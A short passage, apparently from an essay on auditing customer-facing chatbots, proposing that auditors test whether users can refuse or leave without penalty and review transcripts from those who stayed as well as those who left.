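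**Customers should be able to leave without penalty.** The auditor can pose as a customer and decline to discuss the subject at the first question, halfway through a session and again after a month, to check whether the chatbot follows the rules for refusals proposed earlier. A customer who refuses should not lose her records or a discount. The auditor can also compare the number of steps it takes to stop with the number it took to start.

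Free exit makes the claim that the person has the final say meaningful, but it helps only those who realise they might want to leave. Niklas would probably use it, but Olive, who went along with nearly everything her therapist said, might see no reason to. So the fact that few people leave isn't evidence that the chatbot treated them well, and the auditor should show transcripts to people who stayed as well as those who left.
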